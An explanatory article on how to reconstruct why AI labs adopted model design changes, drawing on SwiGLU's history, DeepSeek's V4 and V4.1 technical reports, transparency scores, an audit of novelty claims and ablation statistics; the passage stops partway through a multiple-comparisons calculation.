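# Tracing why AI labs adopted design changes: technical reports, ablation tables and practitioner accounts

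## What does it mean to know why a lab changed a model's design?

Labs that build large language models change the design of those models from one release to the next. They may swap one mathematical function for another, add a normalisation step or alter how the model draws on earlier text. Design provenance is the history of where the idea for such a change came from, why someone tried it and why the developers kept it. Developers publish a good deal about what they changed but rather little about why. Anyone who wants the reasons has to piece them together from technical reports (developers' own documents on how they built a model), experiments, citations, code, interviews and surviving working records. Much of the interest in doing so comes from wanting to know whether a change grew out of an understanding of how models work inside or out of trial and error that would have found it anyway.

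In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, a short paper from Google, Shazeer (2020) tested new versions of a model's feed-forward layer in which one set of computed values multiplies, or "gates", another. The gated versions did better than the ordinary ones. He offered no explanation, and his conclusion ends with "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." One of his variants, SwiGLU, has since become the usual choice. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports its use in Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen, and *Prox* (2026) adds Mistral. SwiGLU spread across the industry because of no known mechanism, only a measured improvement, and Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still describe the reasons for its advantage as unclear.

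### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, so that the model puts more probability on the tokens that really come next in a large body of text. The pretraining loss is the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right one. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss:

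$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss, from which perplexity is calculated, does not always track performance on practical tasks.

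Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

In the attention block, learned matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score for how relevant one position is to another. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

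$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token has no access to later ones. Each block runs several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head. The weights in a head always add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful.

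The ordinary feed-forward block multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero (the ReLU function) and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix and a product:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{ReLU}}(x) = \max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2, \qquad \text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

The sign $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $\text{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

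Residual connections and normalisation hold the layer together. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input, which leaves a direct path through the whole stack. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, for instance by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. With $h$ for the vector that enters a layer and $N$ for normalisation, a typical layer computes

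$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(N(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{FFN}(N(h'))$$

In an ablation, researchers train or run a model with and without one component to measure what that component does. The comparison is controlled when only the component differs and model size, data and training tokens match. Two runs that differ only in random seed still end at slightly different losses. This variation is called the noise floor, and a gain smaller than it is weak evidence that the component helps.

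Shazeer's experiment fits this description fairly well. He used a model that fills in deleted stretches of text, and he cut the width of the gated layers from 3,072 to 2,048 so that their third matrix would not increase the total parameters or computation. After 524,288 training steps, the ReLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text and the SwiGLU model reached 1.636 (perplexities of 5.35 and 5.13). He trained each model for this long only once. He also trained four models of each design for an eighth as many steps, and SwiGLU's lead of 0.053 in log-perplexity was several times the spread between those runs.

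His results also suggest that most of the gain comes from the gate's multiplication, though they don't explain why multiplying helps. A gated layer with no activation function, which just multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, scored 1.648, achieving about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over plain ReLU. Swish without a gate scored 1.683, slightly worse than plain ReLU.

### Origin, motive, selection and effect

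Someone who asks why LLaMA has SwiGLU layers may want to know where the idea came from (its origin), why it was tried (the motive), why it was kept over the alternatives (selection), or what it contributes to the finished model (its effect). People tend to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, but for SwiGLU the answers differ.

SwiGLU is Shazeer's combination of two earlier ideas, gates and the Swish activation function, inside a transformer. Gates go back to the recurrent networks of the 1990s. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues simplified them into the gated linear unit in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), for a kind of language model that predates the transformer. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le discovered Swish by automatic search, a form of trial and error, in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017).

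The motive depends on whom one asks. Dauphin and colleagues had a worked-out reason. In a deep network the training signal, or gradient, travels backwards through every layer, and it fades away if each layer shrinks it a little. The older gate had the form $\tanh(X) \otimes \sigma(X)$, and both terms of its gradient carry a factor that shrinks the signal. The gated linear unit drops the tanh, which gives

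$$\nabla[X \otimes \sigma(X)] = \nabla X \otimes \sigma(X) + X \otimes \sigma'(X)\,\nabla X$$

The first term passes the gradient through without such a factor wherever the gate is open. They compared the two gates and found that theirs learned faster and reached a better perplexity. Shazeer does not repeat this argument; he notes that other functions could replace the sigmoid, and tries them. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta name PaLM as their inspiration for using SwiGLU, and the only reason they give is "to improve the performance".

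The choice of SwiGLU is harder to explain than the layer's success suggests, because it did not win Shazeer's main comparison. GEGLU, a gated layer with a different activation function, scored slightly better, at 1.633 to SwiGLU's 1.636. That gap is far too small to matter, and SwiGLU scored higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 74.56 to 73.96. A developer could have picked either one based on these results. LLaMA probably followed the precedent of PaLM, which it credits, though this is a guess from a one-line acknowledgement.

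Developers can also reject the option that scores better. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, describe the experiments behind BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, SwiGLU averaged 42.95 on their tasks and GELU, an ungated function, averaged 42.79. They chose GELU for BLOOM because SwiGLU had seemed slower to run. Later measurements showed that most of the slowdown came from the layer's width of 5,456, which did not divide evenly into the units in which the graphics chips process work. The paper recommends SwiGLU for future models. A reader who knew only BLOOM's final design might wrongly conclude that the team chose GELU because gating had not improved the scores.

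There is decent evidence that gated layers help, but the benefit depends on the setup. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many published changes in one shared codebase. Gated layers kept their advantage, with GEGLU lowering the loss from 1.865 to 1.807. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, used SwiGLU as their baseline in a model of 1.2 billion parameters. GEGLU scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher, well within the noise. An ungated layer that squares the output of ReLU scored 2.36 standard deviations higher than SwiGLU, although the difference does not survive a correction for the number of designs they tested. So the measured benefit of a gate over plain ReLU does not show that a gate is necessary.

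Researchers have since proposed explanations for the effect, but they disagree about its cause. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to faster learning. They study a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The lower the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, the fewer steps training needs. For two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions, they prove that gating reduces this ratio from the order of $n/d$ to the order of $n/d^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is their dimension. In their experiments with larger models, gating barely changed the gap between training and test performance, which is consistent with an explanation based on speed.

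Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, looks instead at the functions a layer can represent. An ungated ReLU layer builds its output from straight pieces, while a gated one uses pieces of parabola, which follow a smooth curve more closely. On one-dimensional curves, the gated layer's error therefore falls with the cube of the number of parameters, compared with the square for the ungated layer. Queiruga says only that this "may be a factor" in large models, and the advantage disappeared on one real dataset, of California house prices. The squared ReLU that did well for Zhao and colleagues is also made of parabolas, which is consistent with his account, but they didn't design their experiment to test it.

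Both explanations were worked out after SwiGLU had proved useful. Either could be correct without explaining why Google or Meta adopted it, because neither existed at the time.

The counterfactual contribution of an insight is the difference it made compared with a world in which nobody had it. For SwiGLU in 2020, that difference seems close to zero. All five gated variants in Shazeer's paper beat the ReLU baseline, so anyone who tried one would probably have seen a gain, whether or not they had a theory. The gradient argument of 2016 has a stronger claim to have made a difference, since it helped produce the unit that Shazeer later picked up. How much credit understanding deserves can therefore depend on how far back one traces a design's history.

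### Discovery, justification and the written paper

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that applies to part of this problem. He separated the context of discovery (how a thinker actually arrives at a result) from the context of justification (the grounds on which others should accept it). A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream has no bearing on whether experiments support it. Reichenbach thought philosophy should study justification and leave discovery to psychology. Origin and motive belong to discovery, whereas an ablation belongs to justification and can be flawless without revealing anything about how the idea came up.

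The line between discovering a good design and justifying it is not sharp in machine learning. Thomas Kuhn, among others, doubted that it could be drawn cleanly in any science. When a researcher trains eight variants and keeps the ones with the lowest loss, the same results lead to the discovery and provide the evidence for it. The decision to adopt a design also belongs partly to each, since developers weigh evidence along with cost, deadlines and habit.

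In a 1963 talk, "Is the scientific paper a fraud?", the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the standard format of a paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work. He was not accusing anyone of faking data. A paper presents its observations first and draws its conclusion from them at the end, as if the scientist had begun with an empty mind. In practice, a hunch comes first and determines which observations the scientist makes, so Medawar wanted the discussion section moved to the front.

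Papers on model design have a version of this problem because researchers write the introduction after they know the result, and an introduction reads better with a reason in it. A sentence such as "we add this component to stabilise training" might give the team's reason at the time of the change or the most respectable rationale available when they wrote the paper, and the wording would be the same. Shazeer was unusual in making a joke instead of giving a reason. Papers that don't record why a team made a change don't always support it with controlled comparisons either. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found such comparisons for only 19 of 73 novelty claims in a sample of release reports.

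### What hangs on it for interpretability

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the computations a trained network performs. Many of them hope to make AI safer, for example by catching a model that deceives its users. The same knowledge might also help developers build more capable models sooner. Someone who thinks capabilities are already advancing faster than safety would see that as a drawback and weigh it when deciding what to publish or fund, while a company that pays for the research may see it as a benefit. If the effect on capabilities is negligible, both can largely ignore it.

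General arguments are little help in deciding whether understanding a network leads to better designs. Engineers who understand a machine may plausibly improve it faster, but labs with enormous computing budgets may just as plausibly find what works by trying things. SwiGLU is a clear example of trial and error, but its inventor disclaimed any understanding of why it worked, so it cannot show how often understanding helps. More useful evidence would come from cases where researchers did find something inside the network and a related design change followed. Some people claim this happened with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what came after it.

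To credit interpretability with such a change, we would want to know that the finding came first and that the developers knew of it. We would also want some sign that the finding affected what they tried or kept, a measurement showing that the change helped, and a reason to doubt that they would soon have made the same change without the finding. Publication dates can establish the order of events, but neither they nor a good ablation can show what an engineer was thinking.

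## What do technical reports and model cards say about the reasons?

The obvious place to look for a developer's reasons is the document it publishes with a model. How much that document contains depends largely on whether the release is open or closed. Developers of open-weight models make the design public by letting anyone download the trained parameters and the code that runs them, while developers of closed models sell access and can keep the design secret.

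The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in March 2023, describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further on human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training method and data, citing competition and safety. Readers can't use the report to find out why OpenAI changed a component because it doesn't identify the components.

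Since 2023, researchers at Stanford have scored the major developers on 100 indicators of transparency. In the first edition, OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4 against an average of 37, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had kept the model's architecture secret, but the index also gives points for other disclosures, such as those about risks and how the company mitigates them. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most opaque about their training data and compute (the computing power used for training). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several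 of them harder to meet. Even a high score would not guarantee that a company had explained its design choices, since it could fully disclose its data and compute without giving reasons for those choices.

Model cards are also poorly suited to explaining design changes. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 to tell people what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. Türkoğlu points out that the format does not require developers to separate the new parts of a model from the borrowed ones, or to test the new ones. A developer can complete every section without giving reasons for the design. Developers of closed models often publish a longer, related document called a system card, but it deals mostly with safety testing. Official documents for closed models therefore tend to contain little about why a design changed.

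### Four grades of reason in one report

Open releases offer more explanation. *DeepSeek-V4*, a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026), describes two open-weight models that can read up to a million tokens at once. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. How fully DeepSeek explains its design choices varies, from no reason to a mathematical argument.

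One change comes with no reason. The router in V4's mixture of experts chooses experts for each token by an affinity score, which also sets the weight of their outputs. In V3, the previous generation, the score was the sigmoid of a raw number $z$. In V4 it is the square root of a function called softplus:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sqrt{\ln(1+e^{z})}$$

DeepSeek announces the switch in one sentence and gives no reason for it there, in its account of training instability, or in its closing discussion of limitations.

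We can guess at a motive from the mathematics. The sigmoid levels off at 1, whereas the new function keeps growing. As $z$ goes from 4 to 8, the sigmoid rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, but the new score rises from 2.00 to 2.83. A router with the new function can therefore still separate two experts that both score highly, and it still gets a useful gradient when it does. The sentence in the report fits this explanation, but DeepSeek may instead have tried a dozen functions and kept the one with the lowest loss, which is roughly how Swish was found.

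Multi-token prediction is a training method in which an extra module predicts a further token beyond the next one. DeepSeek says it kept the method unchanged in V4-Pro because it had "been validated in DeepSeek-V3", so the reason for adopting it in the first place would have to come from V3. The earlier validation may have been sound, since Türkoğlu found controlled comparisons for two of the three novelty claims in the V3 report. But V3 was less than half the size of V4-Pro and had a different attention mechanism, and DeepSeek does not mention checking that the benefit carried over.

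DeepSeek gives a fuller reason for changing the residual connections. An ordinary residual connection carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Hyper-connections, which other researchers had proposed, carry several (four in V4) and mix them on the way:

$$H_{\text{next}} = R\,H + w_{\text{out}}\,F(w_{\text{in}}\,H)$$

Here $H$ holds the four vectors before a layer $F$. The weights $w_{\text{in}}$ combine them into the layer's single input vector, $w_{\text{out}}$ spreads the layer's output over the four, and the matrix $R$ mixes the four with one another. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many such layers.

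The equation shows how that can happen. A signal from the bottom of the stack passes through the $R$ of every layer in turn, and if each of sixty matrices stretched it by 10%, it would end up about 300 times as large. DeepSeek therefore forces each $R$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to one. Such a matrix cannot lengthen a vector, and because the product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, this holds at any depth. The software imposes the constraint by making all entries positive, then alternately rescaling the columns and the rows for twenty rounds. After considerable optimisation, the new connections, including this step, add 6.7% to the running time of a training stage.

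A reader can check most of this argument by hand. It explains the constraint, but not why DeepSeek wanted hyper-connections. For that, the team mentions only their "potential in improving model performance" and cites a separate paper on the constrained version.

Finally, a report may assert a benefit without showing an experiment that supports it. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, and V4 uses one called Muon for most of its weight matrices. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats each matrix as a whole. It takes the accumulated gradient, which can be decomposed as $M = U\Sigma V^T$, and replaces it with approximately $UV^T$. The update is then about equally large in every direction the gradient contains, instead of being concentrated in the few strongest. DeepSeek says it chose Muon "due to its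 faster convergence and improved training stability". It cites two earlier works and shows no run of V4 with AdamW. The claim may well be right, but we can't tell whether the team saw the benefit in its own trials or took it from the papers it cites.

### Reasons outside the architecture overview

DeepSeek gives several reasons for V4's design outside the overview of its architecture. Under "other details" of attention, it explains that it normalises queries and keys to stop attention scores from exploding, and that this "may improve training stability". In the section on the optimiser, Muon, it explains that it left out QK-Clip, a technique others had used with Muon for the same purpose, because the normalisation already holds the scores down.

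The same list of details contains one of the report's clearest reasons for a design change. V4 saves memory by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into blocks of 4 tokens in some layers and 128 in others. A token can attend only to earlier blocks, because its own block also contains later tokens. In a layer with blocks of 128, this would hide up to 127 of the tokens just before it, which are often the ones that matter most. DeepSeek therefore adds a second branch of attention that gives each token direct access to the most recent 128 tokens. This reason follows from the rest of the design, so readers can accept it without relying on anyone's memory of how the idea arose.

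DeepSeek also adopted two changes without fully understanding why they worked. During training, the loss repeatedly spiked. The team found that the spikes coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse. It stopped the spikes by having the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, and by capping the values inside SwiGLU at 10. The team writes that the underlying principles "remain insufficiently understood". Shazeer was similarly unable to explain why SwiGLU worked.

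DeepSeek gives a broader motive only in the conclusion, where it says it kept many components and tricks that had passed preliminary tests "to minimize risk", which made the architecture rather complicated. It doesn't say which ones. The new affinity function could be among them, in which case DeepSeek tested it but didn't publish the result. Caution might also explain why V4 still uses SwiGLU, even though DeepSeek's suggestions for hardware makers include replacing it with a function that takes less compute because it needs no exponentials or divisions. The next model also kept SwiGLU.

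### Serving cost as a motive

DeepSeek gave a much more pointed rationale for that next model. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text, so that it need not recompute them for each new token. It must also process the whole prompt before it can write anything, a phase known as prefill. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek (2026) argues that AI agents, which read a great deal and call tools repeatedly, have made the KV cache and prefill the main obstacle to cheaper deployment, and it presents the new architecture as the answer. Efficiency was prominent in V4 as well. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2.

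To cut prefill, V4.1-Flash computes some of its keys and values in an unusual way. The model has $L = 40$ layers, and normally each of the $N$ tokens in a prompt would pass through all of them. Here the upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values directly from the output of layer 20. Most of the prompt can therefore stop halfway, and only the last $n_{\text{win}} = 128$ tokens go on to the top:

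$$NL \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{NL}{2} + n_{\text{win}}\,\frac{L}{2}$$

This halves the work for a long prompt. DeepSeek says the design was inspired by YOCO, an earlier architecture in which the upper half of the layers shares a cache made by the lower half. The report therefore explains where this design came from as well as why DeepSeek adopted it.

The cache shrinks in three ways at once: the model merges tokens, shares entries between layers and stores each number in four bits. DeepSeek gives the result as 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash, and the published settings allow a reader to reconstruct it. A stored entry has 512 numbers, which take 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. A small extra key that helps the model decide which entries to read adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356. Three of the lower layers keep one such entry for every two tokens,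 one upper layer keeps one for every token, and the remaining layers with long-range attention borrow from these four:

$$\left(3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1\right) \times 356 = 890$$

Each term in this sum is a design decision, and readers can calculate how much it contributes to the stated goal. Claims about stability or model quality are much harder to verify from a report. For example, DeepSeek describes the loss of quality from several of its savings as "negligible" or "marginal" without giving figures beside the claim.

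Because of this goal, DeepSeek also rejected options that performed better. It removed a small convolution from Engram, a memory module in the model, because the performance gain did not justify the extra complexity in the software that serves the model. For some of the four-bit numbers, it chose a format that runs on more kinds of hardware, even though alternatives had been more accurate in its experiments. BLOOM's developers had decided against SwiGLU for a similar reason.

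DeepSeek explains one of its cost savings partly by a finding about how information moves through a network. In a layer with a 128-token window, information can travel back at most 128 tokens. Over 20 layers it could in theory travel 2,560, so rebuilding the missing short-range keys and values exactly would mean rerunning that many tokens through the upper layers. Earlier research had found that such attention reaches much less far in practice. "Motivated by this observation", DeepSeek reruns only the last 128 tokens and accepts an approximate result. The change is to how the model processes a prompt, and the finding is much coarser than the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. The pressure to cut costs might also have led the team to try the shortcut without the finding.

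### How often do reports test what they claim?

The two DeepSeek reports are unusually detailed, so generalising from them would be rash. Türkoğlu looked at a wider sample. He started with the 171 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's transformers, a popular software library, as of 13 November 2026. He found a suitable report for 64 of them and drew 40 of those at random, stratified by year. He defines a novelty claim as anything about architecture or training that the developers present as new in the abstract, the introduction or the list of contributions.

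Twelve reports made no such claim and the other 28 made 73. He sorted these by the evidence that came with them:

| Evidence in the report | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison with and without the new part | 19 | 26% |
| Comparison in which other things changed too | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Eleven of the 28 reports contained a controlled test of at least one claim, but only four tested every claim they made. DeepSeek-V4 made three claims but gave no comparison for any of them. Many reports also left out training details. Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the compute and 2 described the mixture of training data well enough for someone to rebuild it. Only the report for a model called OLMoE gave all three.

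These counts are softer than they look. Two language models did the coding, a third settled their disagreements, and no human has checked the result. A script confirmed that each quotation exists in the report, which does not show that the coder understood it. Türkoğlu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. On the type of evidence, the two coders agreed on 78% of the claims that both had listed. Chance would have given about 33%, so kappa comes to 0.67, which is decent but not high. For the data mixture it was only 0.30. A larger worry is what counts as a claim at all. The coders both listed 51 claims, and another 53 appeared on only one of their lists. The third model had to rule on those, and its reading decided 33 of the final 73.

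Türkoğlu also sees no clear trend between 2024 and 2025, which seems right with numbers this small. Only 3 of the 27 claims from 2025 had a controlled comparison, against 11 of 28 in 2024. But 9 of those 27 claims came from a single report, on LongCat-Flash, and none of the 9 had a controlled comparison. Three of the 8 reports from 2025 tested at least one claim, compared with 5 of the 10 from 2024.

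The sample probably makes the industry look better than a full survey would, because it leaves out closed models and the 80 architectures whose documentation links to no paper. But the audit may also understate how much testing developers did. He coded only what each report contains, so an experiment in a companion paper, such as the one on constrained hyper-connections, would not count, and a developer may have made a comparison without reporting it. The audit shows that readers of these reports usually can't see a clean test of what the developers call new, but it doesn't show whether the developers had seen one when they made their decision.

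### What reports leave out

Labs sometimes say why they omit information. OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding details about GPT-4. In most cases, though, we can only guess. Türkoğlu classifies DeepSeek's V4 report as giving no figure for compute and only a partial account of the data. DeepSeek might have wanted to protect an advantage, save space or avoid an awkward question about its hardware, so the omissions alone don't establish that it was being secretive.

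Technical reports tend to emphasise new techniques. The abstract of the V4 report presents three upgrades (compressed attention, constrained hyper-connections and Muon), and the body devotes pages of equations to them but only a sentence to the affinity function. This emphasis shows what DeepSeek wanted to advertise, but it is weak evidence of what improved the model, since the minor changes and new training data might have contributed as much. Türkoğlu suspects that incentives play a part, because a named change gives a team something to announce, while a controlled test uses compute that could have gone into the model. He calls this a conjecture and did not measure it. One exception is the V4.1-Flash report, in which DeepSeek states that the later training stages contain no new algorithms and credits "essentially all" of the gains from those stages to better data and training environments.

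Reports mostly leave out failed attempts. DeepSeek's account of stabilising V4 mentions rollbacks to an earlier state, which did not stop the spikes from returning, and the two remedies that worked, but no other attempts. When failures are left out, readers can't see how many guesses were made, so a successful guess looks like insight. Some reports do include negative results. OLMoE describes a controlled test in which shared experts, which process every token, did not help. V4 has a shared expert in every mixture-of-experts layer, a design inherited from earlier DeepSeek models.

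A developer's next report can also reveal failures. DeepSeek's V4 report listed three ways to handle the short-range part of the KV cache when saving a conversation to disk, one of which was to save none of it and recompute it on demand. The V4.1 report says this "proved prohibitive in production", since an exact reconstruction means rerunning 128 tokens for every layer of the model, or 5,504 tokens for the 43 layers of V4-Flash. DeepSeek had also kept multi-token prediction in V4 on the strength of V3, but dropped it from the main training of V4.1-Flash and trained a separate module afterwards to speed up generation. Comparing successive reports is therefore one of the better ways to recover what a single report leaves out, at least for developers that keep publishing.

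The comparison also shows that a stated rationale can change after the work is done. The V4 report describes the 128-token window as a "supplementary attention branch" that makes up for a gap in the compressed attention. The V4.1-Flash report describes the same window as the backbone of V4, which the compressed attention augments. DeepSeek says this view motivated it to simplify the compressed attention and leave the window mostly alone. Both descriptions fit the equations. The later one may reflect what the team learned from running V4, or it may just make a neater introduction to V4.1. Either way, it is poor evidence of why V4's designers added the window.

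It is also hard to know whose thinking a report describes. Both documents carry the byline DeepSeek-AI and list individual names in an appendix, as is common for projects that can involve hundreds of people. The people who found hyper-connections unstable may be an entirely different group from those who changed the affinity function, but both groups appear as "we". An engineer may have tried a component because of a paper on attention, and a manager may have approved it because it saved memory. The report will normally give one of those reasons, and readers can't tell whose it was.

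## What can an ablation table show?

When a report tests a new component, the result usually appears as a row in a table of scores. A controlled test is usually the best public evidence of what a component does, but Türkoğlu found one for only about a quarter of novelty claims.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how one team ran these tests for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The team began with a design known to work and changed one thing at a time. If a change altered the parameter count much, they adjusted the model's width or number of layers to compensate. For most architecture tests, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on one machine with eight graphics processors. For others, they trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens instead of the 11 trillion used in the final run. When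 a change helps, they advise adding it to the baseline and testing the next change against that.

The team ran more than 100 ablations, which took 115,200 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Because ablations take this much compute, even a careful team can test only a fraction of the possible designs.

An ablation of this kind estimates a difference:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{with}}(N, D, R) - s_{\text{without}}(N, D, R)$$

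Here $s$ is the score, $N$ the size of the model, $D$ the training data and $R$ the rest of the recipe, such as the optimiser and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). The result applies to those values of $N$, $D$ and $R$. Extending it to a model a hundred times larger is a further inference, which may be reasonable but needs its own support.

The difference measures the component's effect, and it can explain why the developers kept the component only if they had the result when they decided. Tables rarely give the date of an experiment. A team that tested a component, saw a gain and adopted it would print the same row as a team that copied the component from a rival's model and ran the ablation months later because readers expect one. Hugging Face ran ablations both before and during training, and those run during training can't have influenced the initial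 architecture.

### Retesting other people's changes

Inventors have an interest in seeing their ideas succeed, so independent tests are especially useful. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes in one codebase at Google. They applied each to a model with about 223 million parameters and mostly kept the training settings fixed. To estimate how much results varied between runs, they trained every version five times, each for an eighth of the full run.

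Most of the changes did not help. Many of those that did were small, such as a different activation function, or else added parameters or slowed the model down. Others, including two kinds of mixture of experts, had been invented in the same codebase that the team used for its tests. This suggests that a published gain may depend on unreported details of the software.

Narang and colleagues considered whether they had implemented the other changes badly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. They also tested whether tuning would help the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Early in training, its loss had been 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary model. They tried 25 other configurations, but only two did better than the original, and the best reached 2.265. They concluded that many changes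 do not transfer between codebases and tasks, though retuning one design is weak evidence about the others.

Gated layers were among the successes, but this confirmation was not fully independent. Shazeer co-wrote the paper, and his original experiment had used the same kind of training task and the same number of steps.

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent updated the study in 2026 with newer changes, larger models and a different measure of success. They tested 19 modifications, though they list 20 because they include the unmodified baseline. The baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and resembles Meta's Llama 2. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens, in passages of 1,024 tokens, with the same optimiser and learning rate. Computation per step differed by at most 0.13%. They averaged each model's accuracy on 12 tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading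 comprehension.

Six changes scored at least two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored at least two below it, and seven fell in between. The standard deviation here measures how far repeated baseline runs typically fall from their average. The table shows a selection of the changes, with scores as percentages. The last column shows the difference from the baseline, in points, when the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model.

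| Design | What it changes | Score at 1.2B | Standard deviations from baseline | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 49.22 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Moves the feed-forward block's normalisation to after the residual addition | 48.96 | +3.2 | Training failed |
| QK-norm | Normalises queries and keys before their dot product | 48.82 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
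| Baseline | None | 48.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyper-connections (simplified) | Adds a second, slower residual path | 46.26 | −9.8 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Replaces the residual connection with a learned mix of earlier layers | 42.18 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length | 42.08 | −29.9 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces softmax, so that weights need not add up to one | 32.17 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

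After a correction for the number of tests, only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, HybridNorm's training failed with all three random seeds tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a known weakness of normalising after the residual addition, which lets the values inside the network grow with depth. The larger model has 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

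All seven promising designs that finished training at the larger size, 3 billion parameters, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. This is more encouraging than the paper's headline claim that most modifications still do not transfer. But the team trained the baseline only once at that size, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are inflated. The designs' order also changed a good deal from the smaller size, with Softpick falling from first overall to sixth and a combination of QK-norm with GEGLU rising from seventh to first.

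### How large does a gain have to be?

Whether half a point means anything depends on how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The three baseline runs at 1.2 billion parameters scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. Their average is 0.4829 and their standard deviation is 0.00208, which is the noise floor. QK-norm scored 0.4882, so its lead is

$$z = \frac{0.4882 - 0.4829}{0.00208} \approx 2.5$$

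standard deviations. Suppose that QK-norm did nothing and that the noise followed a bell curve with exactly this spread. A gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would then turn up about 1.2% of the time. Researchers commonly accept a result when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

The trouble is that Zhao and colleagues made 19 such comparisons. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

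$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

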